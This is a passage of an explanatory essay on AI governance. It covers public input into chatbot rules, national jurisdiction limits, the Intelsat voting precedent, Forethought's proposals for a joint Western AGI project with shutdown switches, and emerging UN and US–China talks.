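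Even a large payment may not come with any control over AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The settlement gave authors no control over how Anthropic would use what its models had learned.

### Letting the public help write the rules

Developers have experimented with asking the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Using an online tool called Polis, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, then turned the statements with wide support into a constitution for a chatbot.

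About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with those in the rules Anthropic had written. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one small model on each set and found that the two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories.

Anthropic changed little in its products as a result. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 with about 1,000 people from 19 countries, and adopted some but not all of the changes their answers suggested. In both cases the developer chose the questions and decided which answers to use. Participants advised on how a chatbot should behave, but had no vote on whether the company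 should build a more powerful one.

A citizens' assembly can have more influence. Organisers choose members by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly mattered because parliament had to respond to it and voters made the final decision. A law could require a developer to answer an assembly's recommendations in public, and let a regulator make some of them binding.

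### Where one country's law stops

A country can normally enforce its laws only against people, property and sales it can reach. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download its open-weight models.

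The EU has more leverage over companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. But these companies can withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did with one of its Llama models in 2024.

Europe also relies on the companies it is trying to govern. Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and that European companies had about 15%. The same year, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but many European officials still took the episode as a warning.

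Smaller powers could bargain better with the United States if they worked together. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts of the process. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that these countries and other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the US. They could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, as European countries did with Airbus. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem far-fetched now. The US could retaliate by cutting off cloud services, so the coalition would need alternatives before its threats were believable.

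### How the US lost its majority in Intelsat

The bargain Forethought has in mind resembles the one behind Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the US was far ahead of its allies in this technology, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the US government chose to share the project without much pressure from them. It feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries, and it wanted to impress developing countries before the Soviet Union could.

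Eleven countries and the Vatican were among the first to sign the temporary 1964 agreement on a global communications satellite system. Under its terms, set out in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they invested. The US had about 60% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic. New members could take no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half.

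Those shares gave the US a veto but not complete control. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member, the US, plus another 12.5 points from the other members, who together had only about 40.

The US accepted a commitment to renegotiate because it wanted a quick agreement while its lead was greatest. European governments had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, and they expected to be stronger later. The permanent agreement, published by the United Nations, took effect in 1973:

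| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for shares | Expected use of the network | Actual use |
| Largest possible vote | About 60%, held by the US | 40%, with any excess divided equally among the other governors |
| Important decisions | The US plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |

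The last voting rule ended the American veto. The US had 40% of the votes, enough to stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but a decision could also pass if all but three governors agreed. The US therefore needed at least three allies on the board to block a decision.

Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. It later faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

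### One project or several?

Forethought's 2026 proposal would give the US 52% of the votes in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be the other founders. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Members would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. Half the data centres would be in the US, but every founder would have a switch to shut them all down.

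A single project could slow down at dangerous moments because it would have no Western competitor. It could also share profits with countries that had no AI industry. Forethought proposes reserving 10% of the shares for countries that agreed not to train frontier models, including some that had invested nothing.

The main objection is that the project would itself be an enormous concentration of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that fewer independent experts would be able to expose a secret loyalty, and that the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models. It might not slow the race with China, which could respond by speeding up. Security could improve or worsen, because there would be fewer systems to protect but spies would try harder to get into them. Forethought's best guess was that centralising Western development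 would be harmful on balance, though it was very unsure.

The 2026 proposal tentatively favours a joint project, partly because it compares one with a purely American project as well as with competing companies. Several governments that distrust one another are more likely than a single government to insist on checks. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to an American one, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several companies under strong regulation. Forethought lists concentration of power among its hesitations about that choice.

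Intelsat may also be misleading on the most important point. The US gave up its majority when its allies were catching up, but AI could make the leader stronger between the first agreement and the second. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that after an intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might decide what happened to everyone else, and would then share power only if it chose to. A voting rule can't protect the smaller members if the largest can ignore it, so the shutdown switches would have to work even if the US government tried to disable them, and nobody has shown that they would.

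### What governments are discussing

The existing international bodies for AI are far more modest than Intelsat. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments and others can discuss how to govern it. The panel can't prescribe policy in its reports, and its work excludes military uses. Neither body can inspect a developer or enforce a rule. They give poorer countries information and a place to speak, which matters most for countries with no AI experts of their own.

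The US and China have started separate talks. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Before a summit planned for that month in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

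An alert could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would benefit everyone. But the agenda Bessent described doesn't cover sharing profits, limiting either country's lead, or restricting what a government may do to its own citizens with AI. It also gives other countries no say.
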